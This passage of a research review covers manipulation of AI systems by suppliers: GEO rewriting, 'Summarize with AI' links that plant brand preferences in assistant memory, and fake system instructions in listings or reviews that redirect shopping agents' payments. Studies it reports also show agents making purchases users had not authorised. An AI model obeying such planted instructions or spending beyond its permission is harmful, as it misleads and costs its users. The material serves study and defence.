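| Linear | 24% | Guaranteed if the answer uses every page |

The linear rule is stable because whenever a publisher improves its position, a single quantity, called a potential, rises by exactly the publisher's gain. The potential has an upper limit, so publishers who ignore gains below some minimum, however small, must eventually stop moving.

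The guarantee fails if the answer uses only the pages closest to the question, as a tool that searches the whole web has to do. A small edit can then push a rival's page out of the selection and suddenly change the answer. The paper gives an example in which eight profitable moves return three publishers to where they started, so the cycle can repeat forever.

### Why a stable rule can serve users worse

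The paper also simulated five publishers over up to 1,000 moves, and measured how relevant the answers were to the questions and how relevant the cited pages were to the answers. In most settings, the unstable winner-takes-all rule scored highest on both measures. Publishers made large changes to their pages to win the citation, which usually brought the pages closer to what users had asked about. Publishers were better off under the two gentler rules, because they had less reason to abandon their original pages.

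Winner-takes-all lost its advantage in answer relevance when the answers drew only on publishers' pages and not on the platform's own knowledge. Using more pages made competition more likely to settle under the gentler rules, but using more than two brought in less relevant material and made the answers worse. An operator choosing a rule therefore has to consider answer quality as well as whether competition will settle.

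These results depend on how the model defines what is good for users. It measures relevance by distance and does not represent whether a page is true. An article about an invented concept can match an answer perfectly because the answer came from that article. The results help explain how publishers compete to be relevant, but they don't show that winner-takes-all citation would be good for users when suppliers are willing to lie.

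### Rewarding facts as well as penalizing tricks

*CHASE*, the 20-round simulation mentioned earlier, helps separate the effects of chasing a ranking from the effects of rewriting alone. In each round, some of the lower-ranked pages copied features of the top 10%. The correlation between these features and page quality fell by 0.018 to 0.107, depending on the subject. For three of the subjects, *CHASE* also tested pages that copied randomly chosen features instead. The correlation then fell by 0.036 for news, compared with 0.104 when pages copied the top 10%. For retail and debate, it hardly changed or rose slightly.

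The quality of the pages barely changed in several subjects and improved in retail. But the AI rewriter in the simulation was instructed to keep the facts and invent nothing, and many real suppliers would not give that instruction.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated less scrupulous suppliers in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*. A GEO program repeatedly rewrote product pages while the platform warned its model about manipulation and adapted to each round of rewriting. After five rounds, the pages had accumulated unsupported claims, and the platform's answers were less useful than they would have been without GEO.

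Xu and colleagues explain why a platform may give up on penalizing manipulation. In their model, a page's chance of being cited rises with its quality and falls with its use of manipulative features, and the strength of the penalty multiplies the second effect. If good pages and manipulative pages share features, the penalty also hides good pages. For example, if the best camera reviews are full of statistics, a platform that penalizes statistics will lose those reviews. The platform's best penalty therefore weakens as the correlation between quality and manipulation rises, and above a certain point it is zero.

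Their proposal, VCR, adds a reward for facts that the old version of a page supports and the new version makes easier to find. The platform subtracts a capped credit for these facts from the page's suspicion score, then puts less suspicious pages earlier in the material that the model reads. If a seller of earbuds brings forward their eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and weight, the page gets credit for those three facts, but not for calling the earbuds "industry-leading". The platform doesn't remove any pages, so the model can still use a suspicious page if no other page has the necessary information.

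Xu and colleagues tested VCR against five GEO methods, using three answer engines and three sets of questions. In every setting, VCR had the best combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful, with an average lead of 12.1 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The tests were simulations, and the researchers designed the combined score themselves.

VCR gives suppliers a reason to present facts clearly, but it doesn't verify them. It compares each new version of a page with the supplier's own earlier version, so a false battery-life figure that was there from the start could still earn credit. Under the published algorithm, a page with no recorded edits gets neither credit nor suspicion, so VCR would not demote a newly planted article like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

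For new articles, a platform has to look beyond the text. Tang and colleagues conclude that defenses against paid networks need information about accounts and publishing platforms, because each article reads like an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and pages that AI tools cite very soon after they appear. They haven't tested how well these signs work or how many honest publishers the signs would flag. The information is also split between the company that hosts an article, which has the account's history, and the company that runs the AI search tool, which has the record of what the tool cited and when.

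## Hidden instructions that change an assistant's memory

A company that writes pages for AI search has to compete for a place in every new answer. If it gets a favorable note into an assistant's memory instead, the assistant may use that note whenever the user asks about the subject. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that dozens of companies were trying to insert such notes when people clicked a button on their websites.

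### A preference model written in words

The stored statements that make up an assistant's memory, such as "prefers quiet hotels", do the same job as the vector of numbers that a recommender keeps for each user. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how such a memory works in two steps. During or after a conversation *U*, a writing step *W* adds statements to the memory *M*:

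*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

When the user later asks something new, *U′*, a retrieval step *R* picks out the relevant statements, and the model *G* uses them to write its answer:

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

*U* includes any web page or document the user gave the assistant, so a supplier's words can reach the writing step along with the user's own.

AI assistants save most memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that only 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command. Most automatic memories seem to be faithful, since 84% of the memories in Dash's sample came directly from what users had said. But users who are used to automatic saving have little reason to notice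 a memory added by a hidden instruction.

Memory can affect what an assistant searches for as well as what it writes. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its web searches. It has also become better at following the preferences it remembers, with adherence rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. An assistant that follows real preferences more reliably will probably follow planted ones more reliably too.

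### What Microsoft found

Many websites now have "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open an assistant with a request already written. Microsoft found that some of these requests included instructions to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Readers saw only the button unless they checked the link's full address.

Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 distinct prompts designed to change an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipes. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising copy.

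Ready-made tools let companies use the technique without knowing much about how an assistant's memory works. In June 2025, *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) presented a method called CiteMET to marketers who were losing visitors from ordinary search. A free tool, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, is advertised as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". Microsoft also found a CiteMET code package and website plugins.

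These counts cover only attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a later recommendation. It said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors people had reported earlier. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, still classifies the case as realized harm because companies had actually made the attempts.

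The practice continued after Microsoft's report. In August 2026, Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* described two more vendors with such buttons. One sold software for managing users' consent. The other sold web security and, on pages comparing itself with competitors, invited readers to use the buttons to ask an AI for a second opinion. Reflectiz, which sells a service that detects these links, did not estimate how common they are.

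### Why a note differs from a higher ranking

Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares the practice to search engine optimization and expects it to become big business. The motive is the same, but a search engine ranks pages again for every query and rivals can respond, while a note stays in an assistant's memory. Giorgio Severi explained on a Microsoft (2026) podcast that because the change persists, one successful attack can alter an assistant's behavior many times.

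In lab tests, Pulipaka and colleagues put instructions in documents to make six models save false notes to memory, then tested the notes' effects in new conversations without the documents. The models retrieved 90–95% of the notes meant to influence what the assistant says when the new conversation was on a related subject, and 3–8% when it wasn't. When a note was retrieved in a related conversation, it affected that conversation 42–85% of the time. GPT-5.5 retrieved 92% of these notes in related conversations and was affected by 54% of those it retrieved, so a saved note would affect about five in ten related conversations. Commercial notes were among the easiest to plant.

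The supplier also doesn't have to outbid anyone when the user asks for a recommendation, because the assistant can give full weight from the first day to a note that looks like the user's own preference. The user sees a confident recommendation and has probably forgotten the button from weeks before.

One disadvantage for suppliers is that each note reaches only one user. A thousand fake reviews can mislead everyone who visits a store, but a company planting notes has to get each person to click. Suppliers could also end up competing again within the assistant's memory. If five hotel chains have each planted a note naming that chain as the user's favorite, the assistant again has to choose among them.

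### Separating outside text from the user's words

An assistant can mark text from web pages and documents as untrusted and instruct its model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this defense on models that save their own memories. The table shows how often an attack planted a note meant to influence what the assistant says. The last column shows the results for attacks adapted to the defense.

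| Model | No defense | Outside text marked | Marked, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

The defense worked well for four models and badly for two. Adding an instruction not to save such memories reduced GPT-5.4's rate to 16%, or 26% against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek's stayed above 55%. An operator therefore can't assume that a defense that works on one model will protect another, or the same company's next model.

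This defense also misses the buttons that Microsoft found. The link behind each button puts the supplier's words into the box where the user types, so the assistant receives them as the user's own request. To mark them as outside text, the assistant would have to track which words came from a link.

### Asking the user first

The simplest protection against these links is to make the user press "send". In 2025, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* warned that ChatGPT submitted prompts from links automatically. Several assistants seem to have changed this since, although much of the evidence comes from users who missed the old behavior. In *It's Dead Jim?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who had used such links to make ChatGPT their browser's search engine complained that they now had to do more after the page opened. In November 2025, Jeloudev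 reported in *Copilot Web App* that links no longer filled Copilot's chat box. According to *Live Interactive Demo*, an individual's project page, Gemini has dropped the feature, while Claude fills in the text, displays a warning and waits for the user to send it.

Reflectiz, by contrast, wrote in August 2026 that prompts in such links still ran immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The behavior may have differed by product or changed more than once. If the users' reports are right, some of the buttons Microsoft counted may already have stopped working on some assistants.

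Having to press "send" protects only people who read the prompt. An assistant could also ask before saving a memory, but neither Microsoft nor Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether users would reject a planted note. If it asked every time, at the rate reported in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, it would ask about some 20 automatic memories for each one the user had requested, and people would probably start approving them without reading. It might be better to ask only when a note favors a company or when the conversation included outside text.

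### Recording where a memory came from

Filters that inspect a memory's text have trouble detecting false preferences, because "prefers Brand X" looks the same whether it is true or planted. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that screened memories before saving them blocked none of 360 false ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can also fool systems that rate a memory's trustworthiness by its content, because a confident-sounding falsehood gets a high score.

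An assistant can instead record where each memory came from and subtract points from untrusted sources when ranking memories. *Utility Under Attack* tested this approach in a system where relevance was worth up to 0.45 points. At one setting, the penalty worked no better than having no defense. A corrected setting subtracted 0.245 points, which left a perfectly relevant memory from an untrusted source with 0.205, so it could rank below a trusted memory less than half as relevant. In one test, the penalty kept out every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty has no usable setting.

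Knowing where a memory came from may be more useful for limiting what the memory can justify. An assistant could use a hotel's web page to answer a question about breakfast hours without treating the page as permission to book a room. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a check just before a risky action. The check relies on the platform's own records, because an assistant's summary of a web page can make the page's claims read like facts about the user.

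Records of a memory's origin help only if they survive rewriting. If an assistant reads a supplier's page, saves a summary and later combines that summary with other notes, the result should still count as coming from the page. The system in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps a signed record of each memory's origin and a graph of which earlier memories influenced it. It stopped all three attacks in an artificial test designed to isolate the mechanism. Its guarantee covers only influences strong enough for it to detect, and the test does not show how well it can trace them in ordinary conversations. If the record lists a prompt supplied by a link as the user's own message, the supplier's note would also be recorded as the user's.

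### Letting users inspect and delete memories

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. OpenAI made part of this easier in May 2026 by adding a list of sources below personalized answers, which can show the saved memory or past chat that ChatGPT used. The list only partly helps users see what caused a recommendation. VentureBeat noted at the launch that OpenAI itself says the list "may not show every factor" behind an answer.

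The newer form of ChatGPT's memory may be harder to inspect than the older form, which is a list of separate notes where a user can find a suspicious one and delete it. The newer form continually updates a broader picture of the user and shows a summary that, according to OpenAI, may leave things out. Deleting a memory can also take several steps, because removing a chat doesn't necessarily remove a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. None of these sources reports how often users find planted notes.

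### How much a stored preference should authorize

Even when an assistant's memory is accurate, it may be a poor reason to spend the user's money. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied when a shopping agent should buy without asking. They used real shoppers' reviews of clothes, and hotel reviews, to write scenarios in which an item suited the user's taste, addressed a known concern such as fit, was returnable, and had a normal price. They then changed one or two of these conditions at a time, for example by removing the evidence about fit.

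Fifteen people acted as the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers about 270 cases. The researchers compared these answers with the choices of 16 AI models, under instructions that ranged from asking whenever in doubt to buying without checking.

Even when everything was favorable, 37 of 63 answers from people withheld permission to buy automatically. The models were much more willing to buy. When told that an item was a poor match for the user's taste, they bought it 89% of the time, while only 29% of people's answers allowed the purchase. When evidence about the user's main concern was missing or conflicting, every model held back under the most cautious instruction. But under the most permissive instruction, the models held back in only about 60% of cases. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the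 model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

When a separate, cheaper model checked the evidence before each purchase, the agent no longer bought anything on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, this check led to 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. But the researchers had written the evidence to be clearly sufficient or insufficient, and the evidence on real product pages is rarely so clear.

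People also disagreed about where the limit should be. A simple model trained on each person's own answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with 82% accuracy, compared with 72% for the best single combination of AI model and instruction and 68% for always guessing the person's most common answer. What the simple model learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels. For the one person who had judged every case, its accuracy across the two domains was about 32%, roughly the same as random guessing among three options.

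The participants were role-playing and spent no money. Most came from the researchers' own networks, and two had co-written the paper, although excluding them did not change the main findings. Agreement among participants was low. Because the researchers did not ask the same people twice, they could not fully separate lasting personal differences from uncertainty about the cases.

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's answers into a short written policy and gave it to the AI models. With the policy, the models made the purchase in 11–48% of unauthorized cases, depending on the model, down from 39–87%. But they also missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

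The study did not include planted memories, but if written rules can make an agent more careful, a false rule could make it less careful. A supplier that can plant "prefers Brand X" in an assistant's memory might also try to plant permission to buy Brand X without asking. Models in the study almost never bought above a stated price limit, even when they ignored other warnings. It would be safer for the payment system to enforce that limit, because a note in the assistant's memory could not then raise it.

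## Shopping agents in stores that steer them

The models in Shimizu and colleagues' study judged one item at a time. A full shopping agent also has to search a store, open product pages, compare prices and check out. The store controls those pages and may earn more from some products than others. Steering means presenting a fixed set of options so that the chooser favors what the seller or platform prefers. A store can steer without making false statements, for example by putting paid listings first.

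Between August 2025 and September 2026, several research groups built artificial stores to measure how well agents resist steering. Their results seem to conflict. Larger models and longer reasoning made agents easier to mislead in one test but much harder to mislead in another, though in the second test this was true only while the catalog was small.

### How position, badges and wording affect a choice

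Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose a product from a screenshot for a typical buyer with no particular requirements. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges to separate their effects.

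They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its features, and the agent chooses it with probability

*e*^(*U*ⱼ) / Σ *e*^(*U*ₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products. The table shows what the estimates imply for a product that starts with a 10% chance of selection, if nothing else on the page changes.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
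|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets the store's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains 0.1 in its average rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, and Claude from the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

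Suppliers can also reword a listing. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and had an AI model rewrite its description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before the rewrite and 200 after it. The product's market share rose significantly, by 9 to 24 percentage points, in 6 of the 24 combinations of category and shopping model. The other 18 showed no significant change. The average gain across categories was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model. Each test involved a single rewrite by one seller, so the results don't show what would happen if all eight sellers rewrote their listings.

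A seller who tailors a listing to one model may have to start again when the model changes. Between the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release, the favored row switched from the bottom to the top, and sales shifted substantially among the products.

People respond to such cues too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between two products, one of which sometimes carried an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" Among people, the line raised a product's chance of being chosen by an average of 9.9 percentage points. The increase was larger for eight of the models, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4, at 37.2 points. For GPT-5 it was 13.4 points, but it rose to 53.3 when the two products had the same price and rating. Following the extra line harms the user less in that case,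 because the other product is no cheaper or better rated.

### False claims and fast replies

Sellers can also have their own agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where customers' agents search for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. If an order includes everything the customer asked for, the customer gains the order's value minus its price, and otherwise loses the price.

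The researchers tested one honest business description and five manipulative ones, which used invented awards, invented popularity, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and two versions of fake system instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several tactics, and the fake instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

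Every model, including those that resisted lies, tended to accept the first proposal it received. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by making a better offer.

A longer list of options also made the results worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned.

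### Traps on the way to checkout

Dark patterns are interface designs that lead people to act against their own goals, such as a box for premium shipping that the store has already ticked. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) presents 700 tasks for agents, each containing a dark pattern. Of these, 600 use generated websites and 100 use saved copies of real ones. The agent can always avoid the pattern and still complete the task.

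The table gives results for the 600 generated tasks. The first four models ran in the same simple agent software. An agent can reach the user's goal and still trigger the pattern, for example by buying the right flowers along with an unwanted vase.

| Agent | Triggered the dark pattern | Reached the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 24.0% |
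| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Magnitude | 68.3% | 20.8% |
| o3, in Browser-Use | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 81.0% |

Every agent succeeded at least 98% of the time on copies of the same sites without the dark patterns. The most effective kind of dark pattern was obstruction, which puts extra steps in the way of what the user wants. It worked on the agents at least 85% of the time.

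Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The share of tasks in which the pattern worked rose from 38.5% with the smallest model to 73.7% with the largest. Increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384 raised its share from 37.6% to 71.2%. More reasoning neither helped nor harmed o3.

In one example, longer reasoning backfired. Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that "Air Fryer B" would soon be gone. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more room, it closed the pop-up but later cited it as a possible sign that Air Fryer B was worthwhile, and bought that one.

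### Steering with accurate information

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studies steering that involves no false information. The researchers built nine marketplaces, including stores for groceries, lodging and secondhand goods. Each request to the agent states firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and usually preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is the best on every preference, so the researchers could check whether the agent bought the right one.

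Each task has a neutral version and a steered version with the same products, prices and specifications. In the steered version, the store favors a random set of products that never includes the best one. The agent can still find every relevant fact before it pays.

Across 52 tasks and five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral stores and 17.3% in the steered ones. Purchases of the promoted products rose from 1.3% to 62.8%. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, bought the best product 91.0% of the time in the neutral stores and 53.8% in the steered ones.

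Li and colleagues also turned on one form of steering at a time in 20 general retail tasks. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning.

| Steering in the store | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored listings near the top | 63.3% |
| A default order that puts favored products first | 75.0% |
| Prices that leave out part of the cost until the product page | 83.3% |
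| Preselected extras and bundles | 90.0% |
| Discount labels and highlighted features | 93.3% |
| Extra steps to reach or correct other choices | 95.0% |
| Badges and more prominent ratings | 96.7% |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The two strongest methods control what the agent sees first. The losses from each method used alone add up to 105 points, but using all eight together causes a loss of only 48.3 points, so the methods seem to exploit many of the same weaknesses.

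On these 20 tasks, with all eight methods on, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 51.7% on low reasoning to 90.0% on high. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% on low to 50.0% on medium, then leveled off. Cuvin and colleagues found the opposite for Gemini.

### Why capability seems to help in one test and hurt in another

Part of the conflict comes from scoring. Cuvin and colleagues mainly measure whether the dark pattern worked, and an agent that gets lost early may never reach the pattern. The smallest Qwen model neither triggered the pattern nor reached the goal in at least 49% of its attempts. The largest model triggered the pattern more often, but it also reached the goal 38.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the smallest.

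The same thing happens in CAVEAT. The next table shows three sizes of GPT-5.6 in the steered retail store, all on low reasoning.

| Model | Bought a promoted product | Bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| Luna (smallest) | 13.3% | 0% |
| Terra | 75.0% | 11.7% |
| Sol (largest) | 38.3% | 51.7% |

Luna never bought the right product, though it would look like the safest of the three if judged only by whether it avoided the promoted products. Terra is more capable than Luna and was easier to steer, which fits Cuvin and colleagues' finding that greater capability makes an agent easier to steer. Sol is more capable still, but it was harder to steer than Terra.

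The models also come from different generations. The newest OpenAI model that Cuvin and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 too, and it never bought the best product in the steered store. Both studies therefore found that models from 2025 were easy to steer. The improvement in CAVEAT appears with GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026.

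How much the user specifies probably matters too. "Buy the best air fryer" doesn't define "best", so an agent that reasons for longer may treat a sales message as evidence. A request for the lightest laptop under $1,000 gives the agent a standard to check products against. The agents in ACES and in Cherep and colleagues' main tests had to decide for themselves what was best. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, lines about them lost almost all their effect.

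DECEPTICON also limited its agents to 15 steps, whereas those in CAVEAT had up to 250 and never ran out. Further reasoning is more useful if the agent can open another product page and check. The software differed too, although both studies used Browser-Use, an open-source program for operating a web browser. Cuvin and colleagues got their best result with Browser-Use, but they paired it only with o3, so the result could be due to either the program or the model.

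*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models released between August 2025 and August 2026 on bookings and purchases. An agent succeeded only if it made the right choice, shared no unnecessary personal details, stayed within its authority and reported truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82% and generally rose with model size within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Newer tests thus suggest that more capable models do better, but this one kept reasoning off or low, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps.

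Liu's results for sponsored listings were very different from Li and colleagues'. Putting a more expensive product first with a sponsored label raised its share of bookings only from 11% to 12%. Liu suggests several possible reasons, including that the user had told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option and that all six options and their prices appeared together. The same agents were easy to influence in other ways. When a form had two unnecessary fields marked "recommended", the share of agents that gave away a detail the service didn't need rose from 2.4% to 58%. A customer review containing an instruction for AI assistants to book a certain product raised that product's share of bookings from 12% to 33%.

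An agent can therefore resist one kind of influence and still be vulnerable to another. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) found that larger models were not consistently harder to mislead when setting prices for sellers, either.

### Why the strongest model fell to zero in a large store

GPT-5.6 Sol on high reasoning scored 90.0% both in the steered retail store, which has about 70 products per task, and in a neutral store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When Li and colleagues turned steering on in the larger store, the score fell to 0% over 50 attempts.

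In the small store, six promoted products sat at the top, and the agent could soon reach the products below them. In the large store, promoted products filled the first page. In all 50 attempts, the agent chose a product from that page that met the firm requirements but wasn't the best. More reasoning can help the agent compare products it has seen, but not products it never looks at.

The size of the catalog can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol usually found the best product in the neutral version, even though that product wasn't on the first page there either. Both versions had the same sorting and filtering tools. The steered first page apparently led the model to stop searching early. These five tasks all came from the general retail store, and later models may search further.

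### Three mistakes in the agents' decisions

Li and colleagues read 200 records of agents at work and identified three recurring mistakes, which they then tested separately. The first is stopping the search too early. Considering only a few good options is sensible if the first results are a fair sample, but a store that chooses those results can exploit the habit. Agents opened the page of one inferior product in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. When the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents opened its page in all 60 trials and bought it in 48. The slot did more than make the product visible, since agents had usually opened its page without the slot too and rejected it.

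Agents also adopt priorities that the user never stated. In the large steered store, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and changed only their order. Of the products it had inspected, the agent chose the one that did best on the first-listed preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its explanations, it said that the user had prioritized whichever preference came first. If word order can shift an agent's priorities this easily, a highlighted feature or a discount label, which a store does control, might shift them too.

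The third mistake is committing to a choice before the facts are settled. In 23 cases, an agent found the best product and then ruled it out because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged something, most often by confusing the listed price with the full price. Suppose a store lists a laptop at $700, but the version with enough memory costs $950, while a rival's $850 price includes the memory. An agent that compares the listed prices will wrongly choose the first laptop. When Li and colleagues used only this kind of pricing, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, always the one whose full price appeared later.

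### A buying procedure

Warning an agent about tricks helps only somewhat. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which raised their average success from 23.4% to 42.6%. A second model that examined each page and pointed out the pattern raised the average to 58.3%, still well below the 81.0% that people achieved without a warning. Liu gave two models a checklist of the benchmark's own criteria, and their success rose by only 9 and 5 percentage points.

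Li and colleagues instead propose a procedure, CAVEAT-Harness, that addresses the three mistakes without identifying any particular trick. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's firm requirements, preferences and stated priorities, and this record can't change during the task. The agent can also call a checking tool before it buys. The tool prompts the agent for evidence that the search was complete, such as the total number of results shown on the page, and blocks the purchase if an unknown or conflicting fact could change the decision.

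The agent may rule out a product only if the product fails a firm requirement, or if another product that meets the firm requirements is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. Suppose the user wants a light laptop with a long battery life, and three laptops meet the firm requirements.

| Laptop | Weight | Battery life | Can the agent rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 kg | 10 hours | No |
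| B | 1.3 kg | 14 hours | No |
| C | 1.4 kg | 12 hours | Yes, because B is lighter and lasts longer |

With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the large steered store rose from 0% to 80.0%, or 12 of 15 attempts. When the model was given the same advice as written instructions, without the fixed record or the checking tool, it scored 13.3%. The tool accounted for most of the gain, since the model scored 66.7% with the tool alone and 6.7% with the record alone. In the smaller retail store, the procedure raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.7% to 66.7%, while written instructions raised it to 30.0%.

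The procedure made Terra take 2.6 times as long. The extra time alone doesn't explain the gain, because the written instructions also more than doubled the time. For a cheap purchase, the extra computing might cost more than it saves.

These tasks suit the procedure because one product is always best on everything the user asked for. In the laptop example, the procedure removes C, but choosing between A and B requires knowing how much the user values battery life. Most real purchases involve tradeoffs like this, so the agent would have to ask the user or rely on what it has learned about them, which a supplier may have influenced.

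### Training a weaker model to follow the procedure

The procedure raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that people could run on their own hardware, only from 0% to 4.2% on 16 retail tasks. The procedure specifies what to check, but the model still has to keep track of many products, use the tool properly and recover from its own mistakes over a long browsing session.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model in two stages. They first trained it on successful purchases that GPT-5.6 Sol had made with the procedure in a separate practice store. These examples taught it to use the written record and the tool, but a skilled shopper's examples rarely show how to get back from a wrong page. In the second stage, the smaller model shopped for laptops in the CAVEAT store. The researchers recorded what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done at each point the smaller model reached,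 including after its mistakes, and trained the smaller model on those corrections.

On 16 tasks for other kinds of products, the trained model bought the best product in 22.9% of attempts when it used the procedure. On tasks in lodging stores, which it had not trained in, it bought the best option in 16.7% of attempts, compared with 0% for the untrained model. This suggests that the model learned something more general than the layout of one store. It still missed the best product more than three-quarters of the time, so people who use a small model for privacy or cost may get much less protection.

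### Where suppliers can buy the same effect

In CAVEAT, the platform steers agents toward products chosen at random, so that the results don't depend on the products' quality. On a real platform, suppliers can pay to be favored, most directly through sponsored placement, which was also the most damaging form of steering in CAVEAT.

A sponsored tag makes an agent slightly less likely to choose a product, but the better position that comes with it can more than offset this. Under Allouah and colleagues' estimates, moving a product from the bottom row to a sponsored place in the top row would raise its chance of selection from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, even with the tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chance would rise to only about 11%, so whether an ad makes or loses money may depend on which company's agent is shopping.

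Suppliers can get some of the other effects without buying ads. A seller that sets its own prices can list a cheap basic version and charge more for the one most people need, or offer a discount that earns a label. Fake reviews can raise a product's search rank, as He and colleagues found on Amazon. In a market like Bansal and colleagues', a seller could pay for faster software to get its proposal in first. Outside suppliers would find it harder to arrange preselected extras and awkward menus, which usually depend on the store's page design.

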